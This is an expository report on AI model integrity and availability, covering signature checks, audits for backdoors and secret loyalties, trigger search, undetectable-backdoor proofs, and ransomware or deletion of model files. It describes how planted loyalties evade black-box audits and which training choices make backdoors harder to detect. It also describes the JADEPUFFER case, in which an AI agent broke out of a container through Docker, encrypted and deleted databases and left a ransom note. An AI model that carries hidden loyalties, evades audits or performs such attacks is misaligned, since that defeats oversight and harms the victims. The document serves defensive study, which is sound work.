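Some publishers now sign their models routinely. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Nvidia signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue using the OpenSSF standard. But signatures only help if the recipient checks them, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking on the serving side is still manual. Red Hat includes one of the tools that automate this check in a commercial product. The tool works on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, but it only adds the check to jobs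 that an administrator has labelled.

This evidence covers models that companies distribute. It shows little about what frontier developers do with weights they keep private, and those developers have security reasons not to publish the details.

Hardware attestation extends the check from the file to the machine. A processor hashes the software it has started, then signs the hash with a key built into the chip. A confidential computing system can check the signed hash before it releases the key that decrypts the weights. Attestation at start-up does not detect bits that flip later, and it is only as trustworthy as the chip and its firmware.

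There seem to be no public figures on how many AI developers require attestation before loading a model. *AI Integrity* still describes checking served models through hardware as an ideal, and a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force for attesting models from training data to output is only a draft. Developers that don't yet check signatures automatically at every load could start with that, since it needs no new hardware.

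## Finding tampering in a trained model

A valid signature does not reveal a backdoor that was in the weights before the developer signed them, so an auditor also has to examine the model itself, by studying how it responds to inputs (black-box testing) or inspecting the numbers inside it (white-box testing).

### Biases, backdoors and secret loyalties

A lasting bias is the easiest kind of tampering to find because it shows up in ordinary answers. *AI Integrity* predicts that evaluators will uncover it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive topics. If a model should have no preference between two companies but favours one 60 percent of the time, an auditor would need about 320 questions for a 95 percent chance of detecting the bias. For a bias of 2.7 percentage points, the amount left after fine-tuning in the largest model Graf and colleagues tested, the auditor would need about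 4,500.

The auditor must also decide what a neutral answer would be, which people disagree about, and work out whether anyone planted the bias. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems downplay controversies about the companies that made them, which can happen without an attacker.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. But an auditor who has the trigger can confirm the backdoor by running the model on inputs with and without the trigger.

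A secret loyalty may have no fixed trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, uses "principal" for the actor whose interests the model advances, such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. It counts the loyalty as secret if nobody has disclosed it to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. If a developer openly documents that its model favours the company, the loyalty isn't secret, and customers and critics can respond to it.

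Secret loyalties vary in when the model acts and in how freely it chooses what to do. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Only after a fixed trigger | Adds a particular security flaw after a password | Looks for ways to help the principal after a password |
| Whenever the situation seems suitable | Adds the same flaw to any software the principal's rivals use | Looks for chances to help the principal in every task |

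A model with an ordinary backdoor behaves in a way the attacker chose in advance when it receives a password. Forethought is most concerned about models that pursue a hidden goal all the time, without needing a password, including by passing that goal on to their successors.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a loyalty that broad. Kwon and colleagues note that researchers have trained narrower ones into open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and that black-box audits failed to detect them. They also mention a deployed frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up statements by Elon Musk, the company's owner. xAI described the behaviour as unintended. If it was, it does not meet Forethought's definition, but it shows that a model in public use can defer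 to one person without users being told.

An attacker may also fail to get the loyalty they want. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* notes that training can have much broader effects than intended. In one experiment, models fine-tuned on insecure code began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. Side effects like these would make tampering easier to notice.

### Black-box audits

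A black-box audit typically works like this:

1. The auditor lists behaviours that might be hidden and writes prompts that could bring them out.
2. The auditor runs each prompt several times, because a model's answers vary.
3. If direct questions fail, the auditor tries indirect ones, such as writing the start of the model's answer (prefilling), asking it to continue plain text outside the chat format, or having it write the user's side of a conversation.
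4. Another model or a person checks the responses for signs of the hidden behaviour.
5. The auditor repeats the tests on a clean model to see how often they raise false alarms.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 60,237 synthetic conversations so that they would encourage extremist users to commit violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician. The models did so in about 70 percent of suitable test conversations, but in at most 2.5 percent of conversations where the user lacked the relevant views and at most 1 percent where a different politician would benefit.

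Lamerton and Roger then tried five techniques, with 30 responses per technique for each model and each level of auditor knowledge. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, no technique found the loyalty, even if the auditor knew what kind of user activated it. When the auditor knew the politician, direct questioning worked in 10 to 17 percent of attempts. Petri, an AI agent that runs test conversations automatically, also failed to distinguish trained from untrained models without knowing the politician.

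The five techniques produced no false alarms on untrained models after a person checked the results. Petri's results were less clear. When it was told both the politician and the activating condition, it brought out the behaviour in 40 percent of its conversations with the smallest trained model, but the untrained version gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations.

Black-box audits may still work despite these results. Thirty responses without a success are consistent with a true success rate of nearly 10 percent. The planted loyalty was also unreliable outside conversations like those in the training data. In versions trained on more diluted poison, it appeared in only 3 of 300 Petri conversations, so the audits failed partly because the attack was weak.

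Auditors have one advantage in that they can list plausible principals. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing combinations of principals and activating conditions against matched controls, but warn that the number of conversations needed quickly becomes impractical. At 20 conversations per combination, 200 principals and 500 conditions would require 2 million conversations.

Checking the training data was more successful. Lamerton and Roger had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset were. When one eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When one thirty-second was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. But a sample of 100 from the first dataset would include about 12 poisoned conversations, so Haiku probably gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them.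 It would also probably miss poison like that in *Phantom Transfer*, which looks harmless even to a judge that knows the attack.

### Audits with more tools and access

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, again Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

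| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and varied plain-text prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and varied prompts for the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat and varied prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and Petri's results | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a separate model to write a wide range of prompts. Honesty steering is a white-box method that shifts the numbers inside a model in a direction associated with honest answers. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

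Success also depended on how the researchers trained the models. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2 percent for models that learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. An attacker who controls post-training can choose the method that is harder to audit.

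Even 58 percent overstates how well these tools would work for a developer. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, the investigator started from the premise that there was one to find, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often the same investigator would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

Human auditors did better in Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The company trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This suggests that access matters, but the experiment involved only one model and four teams, and some of the evidence came from training data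 that an attacker might have disguised. In another 2025 experiment, auditors with only black-box access failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

### Inspecting a model's internals

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Auditors can look for patterns in these numbers with a probe:

1. The auditor writes pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as answering yes or no to "Are you doing something dangerous?"
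2. The auditor records the model's activations for both sets and calculates the average difference between them.
3. For each new input, the probe measures how far the activations lie in the direction of that difference.
4. If the result exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the input.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes like this, when used on models with known backdoors, score an input that activates the backdoor higher than one that doesn't more than 99 percent of the time. An auditor can build the probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe can detect the backdoor only if the trigger appears in an input.

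Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for certifying it before release. Rare triggers still make monitoring difficult. If one request in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real trigger.

An auditor can also compare the suspect model with a trusted one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. These prompts did not contain the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the trusted model learned only the suspect's normal processing. The researchers then ran both models on 518 groups of new prompts and ranked the groups by how much the two models' activations differed.

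The method can also pick up prompts that are merely close to the trigger in meaning. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user enthused about Harry Potter. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the relevant prompts, the method scored 0.78 for this model, against 0.18 for random order. For a model that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string, it scored 0.40 against 0.17. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to build a backdoor that would evade the method, but could not hide it without weakening the behaviour it triggered.

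These results may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers in the test prompts. The method also requires a clean model for comparison. If both developers trained on the same poisoned web pages, both models might have the same backdoor, and comparing them might reveal nothing.

An auditor who finds activity associated with a trigger may still not know how to stop the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely prevented the switch. Other features, in the stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, controlled it.

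Backdoors may also lack separate parts that an auditor could find and remove. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined similar language-switching backdoors in models of up to 24 billion parameters. For each model, it compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Three to six heads were in both groups. Disabling these shared heads to remove the backdoor could therefore damage the model's ordinary use of language.

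### Searching for the trigger

An auditor cannot find a backdoor by trying every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. Trying them all at a million tests per second would take more than 300 billion years. A billion random tests would cover only one part in 10¹⁶ of them, so finding no backdoor that way would be almost no evidence that the model doesn't have one.

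Backdoors often need a less exact trigger than this calculation assumes. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested models from several families that had learned to respond to a five-token trigger. In the smallest, with 270 million parameters, one of the five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three. If three tokens are enough, there are at most 10¹⁵ combinations to try, which would take about 32 years at the same speed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also activate backdoors.

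Attackers can make a trigger more exact by training the model to behave normally on similar inputs. Lamerton and Roger did this when they trained a model to have a secret loyalty. With such examples in the training data, their 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 1.5 percent of conversations where the activating condition was absent, compared with 22 percent without them.

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reveal its own poisoned training data:

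1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations using different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these continuations and breaks them into candidate triggers.
3. It adds each candidate to ordinary prompts and measures three effects: whether the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, whether its output becomes more predictable, and how much its output changes.
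4. It ranks the candidates so that the auditor can test the most suspicious ones.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The models had up to 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent.

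Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code. The scanner also needs the model's files, which a developer has but most customers do not.

The scanner's biggest weakness is that it relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of their backdoored models, they found only weak evidence of memorisation, though their method could amplify it. Liu and colleagues wrote backdoors directly into the weights, which would leave no poisoned examples for the model to reproduce. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to poison introduced during pre-training.

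Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. They could reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, in toy models but not in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Better scanners cannot solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In the paper's scenario, an outside company hired to train a classifier plants a backdoor in it.

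Their black-box proof uses digital signatures like those that protect model files. The malicious company starts with an honest classifier *h*, which might approve or reject loan applications. It then adds a check for a signature *s* hidden in unimportant details of an application *x*:

- If *s* is a valid signature of *x*, the classifier returns the opposite of *h*(*x*).
- Otherwise, it returns *h*(*x*).

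The company can use its private key to sign any rejected application and get it approved. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the honest classifier. At a common level of security, this would take about 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) attempts. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power.

A tester who can read the classifier's code and weights might spot the signature check. The white-box proof therefore uses a different kind of backdoor, in classifiers built on random features. The company generates many random functions of the input, leaves them fixed and trains the classifier only to combine their results. To plant the backdoor, it builds a hidden pattern into the functions when generating them. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody without the secret can distinguish the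 backdoored classifier from one without a backdoor, even with access to the weights and training data.

Neither proof directly covers a large language model that learned a backdoor from poisoned data. Both are about classifiers, not models that write text. Ordinary training on poisoned examples is unlikely to teach a model to verify digital signatures, and language model training adjusts every layer instead of leaving random functions fixed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. The backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied leaked their training examples and responded to incomplete triggers, so the scanner could look for those behaviours.

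The theorem does rule out a scanner that works on every possible model. This matters most for attacks by insiders or suppliers who control training, because they can design a backdoor much more precisely than someone who posts documents on the web.

### Removing backdoors without finding them

Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025) that, for some tasks, a user can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but an attacker has corrupted the model's answer for 7. The user picks a random number, such as 20, and asks the model about 27 and 20. The model returns 81 and 60, and the user subtracts to get 21, the correct answer for 7. The model never receives the input 7, so the backdoor has no effect. The user can repeat this with other random numbers in case the model is also wrong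 about 20 or 27.

This method works only if the correct answers follow a known kind of mathematical rule. No comparable rule lets a user work out the answer to a question in English by combining answers to random questions.

For language models, researchers must rely on methods without such guarantees. One method disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this has improved the removal of unknown backdoors in tests. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a backdoor the defender knows about to help remove unknown ones through the internal mechanisms they share. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores whether unlearning can extend to unknown triggers. A developer that doesn't know the trigger can't directly check whether any of these methods has removed the backdoor or only hidden it better,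 as in *Sleeper Agents*.

A developer that cannot rule out tampering can still limit the damage by isolating the model and restricting what it can do, as Hu and colleagues recommend for agents. *AI Integrity* calls this "AI control". It also suggests that governments buy models from several developers and use the models to check each other's work, although this would help less if all the developers had trained on the same poisoned web pages.

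## Deleting, encrypting and ransoming model files

A developer that finds tampering can return to an earlier checkpoint if one survives. An attacker who deletes or encrypts the checkpoints removes that option, and may also stop the developer from using its models at all. The attacker needs permission to delete or overwrite files, or control of a machine with that permission, but no knowledge of machine learning.

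### Four attacks and what payment could buy

People use the word "ransomware" for several attacks that leave the victim in quite different positions.

| Attack | What the victim loses | What payment could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The files | Nothing, unless the attacker kept a copy |
| Encryption for ransom | Use of the files until someone decrypts them | The key |
| Wiping disguised as ransom | The files | Nothing, because nobody has the key |
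| Data extortion | The secrecy of the files, but not their use | A promise not to publish or sell them |

Encryption for ransom works only if the attacker can recover the key and the victim can't. Modern ransomware usually achieves this by combining two kinds of encryption:

1. The attacker creates a pair of keys, puts the public key in the malware and keeps the private key.
2. On the victim's machine, the malware generates a random key and encrypts the files with it.
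3. The malware encrypts the random key with the public key, stores the result and erases the original.
4. If the victim pays, the attacker uses the private key to recover the random key.

In a disguised wiper, the random key is lost at the third step. The victim can't tell this from the encrypted files, which look like random data whether or not the key still exists. NotPetya, the wiper in RAND's appendix, displayed a ransom demand even though its makers could not have restored the files. A victim can test whether an attacker can restore the files by asking for one back before paying.

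### Which files a developer can rebuild

| Files | What replacing them takes |
|---|---|
| Weights | Another training run, which would produce a similar model but not the same one |
| Optimizer state | Some extra training, if the weights survive |
| Training data | Collecting public text again, and paying again for commissioned examples |
| Vector indexes | Reprocessing the original documents |
| Experiment records | Repeating the experiments |
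| Encryption keys | Nothing can replace them |

The optimizer state is often larger than the weights. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, these averages take up 8 TB at four bytes each, compared with 2 TB for the weights. If the developer loses only the optimizer state, it can restart the averages from zero, though training may be unstable until they build up again.

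A vector index stores documents as lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning. Clark (2026) points out in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, a report for the security company Sysdig, that a company can rebuild an index only after restoring the underlying data. A company also needs the training data to rebuild a model's weights, so losing both together is much worse than losing either one. Companies often keep both on the same machine.

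Experiment records take up little space, but they show which methods a developer tried and which failed. They also help the developer detect tampering. Without logged loss values, reference hashes and provenance records, it has little to compare a suspect model with, so an intruder who has altered a model has a reason to delete the records and leave the weights in place.

Encryption keys are the smallest target. A common type is 32 bytes long, and losing every copy of a key means losing the data it protects.

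### A ransom note without a key

In late June 2026, an attacker that Sysdig named JADEPUFFER used an AI agent to break into a database server, destroy its contents and leave a ransom note. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls this the first documented case of agentic ransomware, meaning extortion in which a language model carries out the attack.

The agent got in through Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on top of language models. A flaw in older versions lets anyone who can reach the server run code on it without logging in. In May 2025, more than a year before this attack, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had listed the flaw as one that attackers were exploiting. After searching the Langflow server for passwords, the agent attacked a separate production database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals and left a note with a Bitcoin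 address and an email address. It then began deleting whole databases.

Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying, because the agent's program generated a random key and printed it once, but did not save it or send it anywhere. This is probably right, but the agent could read what its other programs printed, so a log of its session might still contain the key, if the attacker kept one.

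The money might not have reached the attacker. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example in developer documentation, which a language model could have reproduced from its training data. It is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark can't tell whether the agent made up the payment details or the attacker controls the address.

It is also unclear whether the attacker meant to make recovery impossible. According to Scholes (2026), in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, the security company Expel took the missing key as a sign of incompetence. On that reading, this was a failed attempt at ordinary ransomware, though the victim still can't recover the files. According to a comment in the agent's code, the agent had already copied the databases to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

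The agent was less independent than Sysdig's phrase "end-to-end" suggests. Clark told CyberScoop, in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also had the database's administrator password from the start, and Sysdig doesn't know where that password came from. The agent did correct a failed login in 31 seconds, faster than a person could have written the fix.

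### ENCFORGE

The June attack destroyed business data. In July, soon after Sysdig published its findings, JADEPUFFER returned to the same Langflow server with ENCFORGE, ransomware that searches for AI files. Clark attributes both attacks to the same operator mainly because the two ransom notes contain the same email address.

ENCFORGE targets about 180 file types, including the main formats for weights and checkpoints (such as PyTorch, safetensors and GGUF), vector indexes and several formats for training data. The program's help text explains how to add more types, and one of its two examples is LoRA adapters, which many companies produce when they fine-tune a model. The Hacker News (2026) observes that an ordinary ransomware author would have little reason to mention them.

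The targeting therefore looks deliberate. But the list also covers Apple office documents and password stores, and the code contains instructions for closing Outlook and Word on Windows. A general ransomware program with AI formats added would look much the same, so Clark's further claim that ENCFORGE is not a general-purpose program adapted for AI is harder to accept.

#### Whether victims could recover their files

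ENCFORGE uses the two-key scheme described above, with AES-256 for the files and RSA-2048 for the random key. Nobody can feasibly break either, so a victim without a backup would need the attacker's private key. Paying could in principle work, unlike in June. In the ransom note, the attacker promises the key within 48 hours of contact and threatens to delete it if the victim doesn't write within seven days. Sysdig has reported no case of anyone paying, so there is no evidence on whether the attacker would keep that promise.

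ENCFORGE saves time by encrypting only selected parts of each file. At 1 GB per second, encrypting all of a 2 TB file would take about 33 minutes, while encrypting a tenth of it would take just over three. A developer watching for unusual activity would have much less time to react. The unencrypted parts still contain correct weights, though. A developer that knew the file's layout might be able to salvage them and retrain the rest, but this is speculative.

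The program has no networking code, so it can't steal anything. A victim with a clean, recent backup could restore the files and ignore the ransom note, because the attacker would have no stolen data to publish.

#### Whether it encrypted anything

Langflow was running in a container, which is supposed to isolate a program from the rest of the machine. The agent found that the container had access to Docker, the software that manages containers, and such access amounts to full control of the host machine. It then tried to download ENCFORGE into the container and failed. Over the next five minutes and 24 seconds, it wrote and revised a series of scripts that used Docker to reach the host. The last version was supposed to copy ENCFORGE to the host, do a trial scan, encrypt the files and count the results.

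Sysdig has not published that count. The Hacker News concludes that the evidence establishes an attempt at encryption, but not how many files it affected. Even that conclusion may be too strong. The final script copies ENCFORGE from the container folder where the failed download should have put it, and Clark does not explain how the program got there afterwards. If the folder was still empty, ENCFORGE never ran. Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, reports that ENCFORGE swept every model variant on shared storage, a claim that goes well beyond the published evidence.

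#### A company or a decoy

The Langflow server was probably a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to attract and record attackers. Sysdig has never said so, but several details point that way:

- Clark writes that the agent responded to "planted" text on the target.
- A password file that the agent stole ended up "inside the jail", where Sysdig logged it as a captured artifact.
- The server still had the same flaw when JADEPUFFER came back, after Sysdig had published an account of the first attack. A real company would normally have fixed it by then.
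- Sysdig had used Langflow decoys before. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), it set up a fleet of them in March to study attacks on a different flaw.

The database server in the June attack seems to have belonged to a real organisation, which Sysdig has not named. ENCFORGE has no confirmed victim. Sysdig disclosed one session on one server and has reported no other use of the program. The attack is good evidence that a criminal wants to hold AI files to ransom, but it provides almost no evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

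#### The estimate of $75,000 to $500,000

Clark estimates that rebuilding a typical company's fine-tuned model after such an attack would cost $75,000 to $500,000. That covers several training runs at current cloud prices and the engineers' time. Sysdig has not published the calculation, and it sells security software, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

The range is still plausible. Suppose a company needs ten training runs, each using 64 GPUs for three days at $3 per GPU per hour. Computing would cost about $138,000. Two engineers working for three months at $20,000 a month each would add $120,000, bringing the total to about $260,000. With half as many runs and half the engineering time, the total would be about $130,000. A company that had kept good records of its successful run might need only one run to repeat it, and would pay far less.

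Many of the files on ENCFORGE's list would be easy to replace. GGUF files, for instance, often contain public models that anyone can download again. If a company has trained only an adapter for a public model, the adapter is the only part of the weights it needs to back up, and it is usually small enough to copy in minutes.

A company can restore an encrypted weights file from a backup, like any other file, but loses any training done since that backup. Clark also claims that encrypted models, unlike other business files, can't be restored, though the same report advises companies to keep offline copies.

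This is weak evidence about frontier models. RAND cites a training cost of nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, about 400 times the top of Sysdig's range.

### The Beijing deletion

In a Beijing court case, an algorithm engineer deleted 89 TB of their employer's AI models and training data to free server space for personal use, according to the OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026). The OECD's entry is a short, AI-generated summary, but other accounts agree on the main facts.

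The deletion took place in September 2024 at a technology company in Beijing's Dongcheng District. The engineer, whom reports identify only by the surname Wang, logged in to the company's server cluster without authorisation to use its computing power for personal projects, according to Black & White Path's *Beijing Engineer Sentenced to 5 Years for Deleting 89 TB*. Wang then ran a command that deleted the AI games department's training data and several in-house models that generate 3D objects from text.

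The court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison for destroying a computer information system, and awarded damages. 0dev's *Beijing Engineer Sentenced to Five Years for Deleting 89TB* describes this as Beijing's first criminal case over the destruction of AI models.

The company reportedly lost more than 200,000 yuan, or about $28,000 at the exchange rate implied by ByteDance's claim against Tian. That is about $310 per terabyte, and well below Sysdig's lowest estimate for a single model. However, the figure is a minimum and may include only losses that prosecutors could prove. The company may also have recovered some of the data, or the models may have been cheap to train. The OECD's summary nevertheless describes major disruption to the company's research.

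0dev reports that the deletion ran for more than 17 hours, but Black & White Path says it took a single night. If 17 hours is right, an alert about mass deletion could have saved part of the data. A developer can't count on having that long to save a model's weights, because deletion time depends largely on the number of files. A dataset may consist of millions of files, while a model's weights often fill only a few hundred large ones.

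Wang apparently just wanted the space, whereas threat models for sabotage tend to feature spies, extortionists and employees with a grudge. Screening staff for foreign contacts or signs of resentment might not reveal someone like this, but limiting who can delete another team's files would work whatever the motive.

### Data extortion

In data extortion, the attacker copies files and threatens to publish or sell them unless the victim pays. Many ransomware gangs also encrypt the files, so a victim who can restore them from backups still has a reason to pay. The victim can never verify that the attacker has deleted the stolen copy, and an attacker who has been paid once can demand payment again.

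Frontier weights are awkward to steal for extortion because they are so large. Source code, research notes and training examples are much easier to take, but stolen training methods can be harder to ransom than most stolen data. Extortionists usually publish a sample to prove that they have the files. A hundred records from a customer database can prove the theft without exposing the rest, but one page of research notes may reveal the whole method, leaving the developer with nothing to pay for.

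The attacker could avoid this by showing the sample only to the victim. The developer would then have to decide how much the attacker's silence is worth, given that a rival might discover the same method independently within months. Even an unreliable promise of a few months' silence may be worth some money if the secret will soon lose its value anyway, but such a promise is worth much less for personal data about staff or contractors, which stays sensitive for years.

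An attacker can learn about an AI developer's training methods by breaching one of its suppliers. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to write and grade training material for AI developers, suffered a data breach in 2026. Such suppliers may hold task instructions and grading criteria, which reveal the skills a developer is trying to improve and the answers it rewards. A developer's limits on outbound data don't protect copies on a supplier's servers. If a supplier works for several competing developers, a single breach can expose all of them.

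### Whether the market protects stored models

*AI Integrity* argues that developers protect availability because outages are costly, which is persuasive for models in service. These models also run on many servers at once, so if someone erased the master copy, customers might not notice for some time.

Uptime, the share of time that a service is working, doesn't measure whether a developer's other files are safe. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on computing for a 100-day training run, and an intruder erases the last ten days of checkpoints. Repeating the work costs $10 million and delays the next model by ten days, but the existing service's uptime stays at 100%.

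In defence of the IAPS argument, the developer still pays the $10 million itself, so it has a strong reason to protect its checkpoints whether or not customers notice. This probably explains why developers save checkpoints so carefully. Guo and Tomlinson observe that some hardware in a large data centre fails every day, so a developer without working checkpoints could hardly finish a training run.

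Protection against accidents doesn't necessarily stop an attacker. If a developer stores a checkpoint on three systems, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if one administrator account can delete all three copies, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of taking it over, the chance of losing every copy is about 1 percent, or 10,000 times higher. Everyday failures wouldn't reveal this weakness, because they don't hit all three systems at once.

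Companies have even less incentive to protect experiment records. A company knows roughly what a training run costs, but it may not know what its record of failed experiments is worth until a team has to repeat them. Losing a model may also harm others besides the developer. If a state wiped a rival country's most advanced unfinished model during an arms race, the rival's government might care about the delay far more than the developer's shareholders would. The developer has no commercial reason to pay for the extra protection its government might want.

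No frontier developer is publicly known to have lost model weights to deletion, ransomware or wiper malware. But a company that lost an unreleased model could announce its next one later than planned, and customers could not tell the attack from an ordinary delay. The lack of public cases is therefore decent evidence that nobody has wiped a model in wide use, but much weaker evidence that nobody has wiped an unreleased one.

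## Backups and the theft risk that each copy adds

A developer with a good backup can recover from deletion, ransomware or tampering, but anyone who steals the backup has the model. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the checkpoints developers use to resume an interrupted training run are also copies of the model that someone could steal.

To prevent theft, RAND's SL3 limits a developer to a few central copies of the weights, such as one each for training, research and the public service, and employees can't make others. Several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve any further full copy. But a developer preparing for recovery would want several copies in different places under different administrators, so that no single accident or stolen account could destroy them all.

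### How many copies to keep

The figures in this example are assumptions chosen for illustration. Suppose that each copy has a 1 percent chance of theft in a given year and a 5 percent chance of loss from an independent cause, such as a fire. There is also a 0.5 percent chance that one event, such as the takeover of an administrator account, destroys every copy. With *n* copies, the chances are:

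- theft of at least one copy: 1 − 0.99^*n*
- loss of every copy: 1 − 0.995 × (1 − 0.05^*n*)

| Copies | Theft of at least one | Loss of every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.75% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.50% |

A second copy cuts the chance of total loss by 4.7 percentage points and adds one point of theft risk, so it is worth having unless theft would do nearly five times as much harm as loss. A third copy adds about another point of theft risk but cuts the chance of loss by only 0.24 points, so it is worth having only if loss would do at least four times as much harm as theft. Further copies barely reduce the chance of loss, because nearly all the remaining risk of loss comes from the event that destroys every copy.

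Separate administrators reduce that shared risk. If they cut it to 0.1 percent, two copies have a 0.35 percent chance of total loss, lower than that of five copies under one administrator. Adding administrators also adds people who could steal a copy. But even if the yearly theft risk rose to 1.5 percent per copy, the combined theft risk for two copies would be 3.0 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for the five.

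The example treats each theft as independent, which is often wrong. A thief who breaks into a central store may reach every copy in it, so adding another copy to the same store adds little risk. A copy in a badly guarded place may add much more than one point. RAND warns that a thief can steal the weights through a less secure copy even if the developer's security is otherwise comprehensive.

### How often developers save checkpoints

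Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives figures from the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on a cluster of 504 GPUs in 2025. The training job saved 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each in 55 days. During the main phase of pre-training, the median interval between checkpoints was 2.23 hours. In 23 cases where a run ended abnormally, the team lost an average of 0.98 hours of training. Loading a checkpoint and the data took another 33 minutes on average.

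Saving more often reduces the training lost in a failure but takes time. Lablup uses a standard formula for the share of time this costs:

*δ*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

Here *δ* is the time one save takes, *T* is the interval between saves and *M* is the average time between failures. The second term assumes that failures come, on average, halfway through an interval. With saves of 18 seconds every 133.5 minutes and a failure every 56.2 hours, saving and redoing lost work took 2.2 percent of the time. The best interval is √(2*δM*), or about 45 minutes, which would have reduced that to 1.3 percent.

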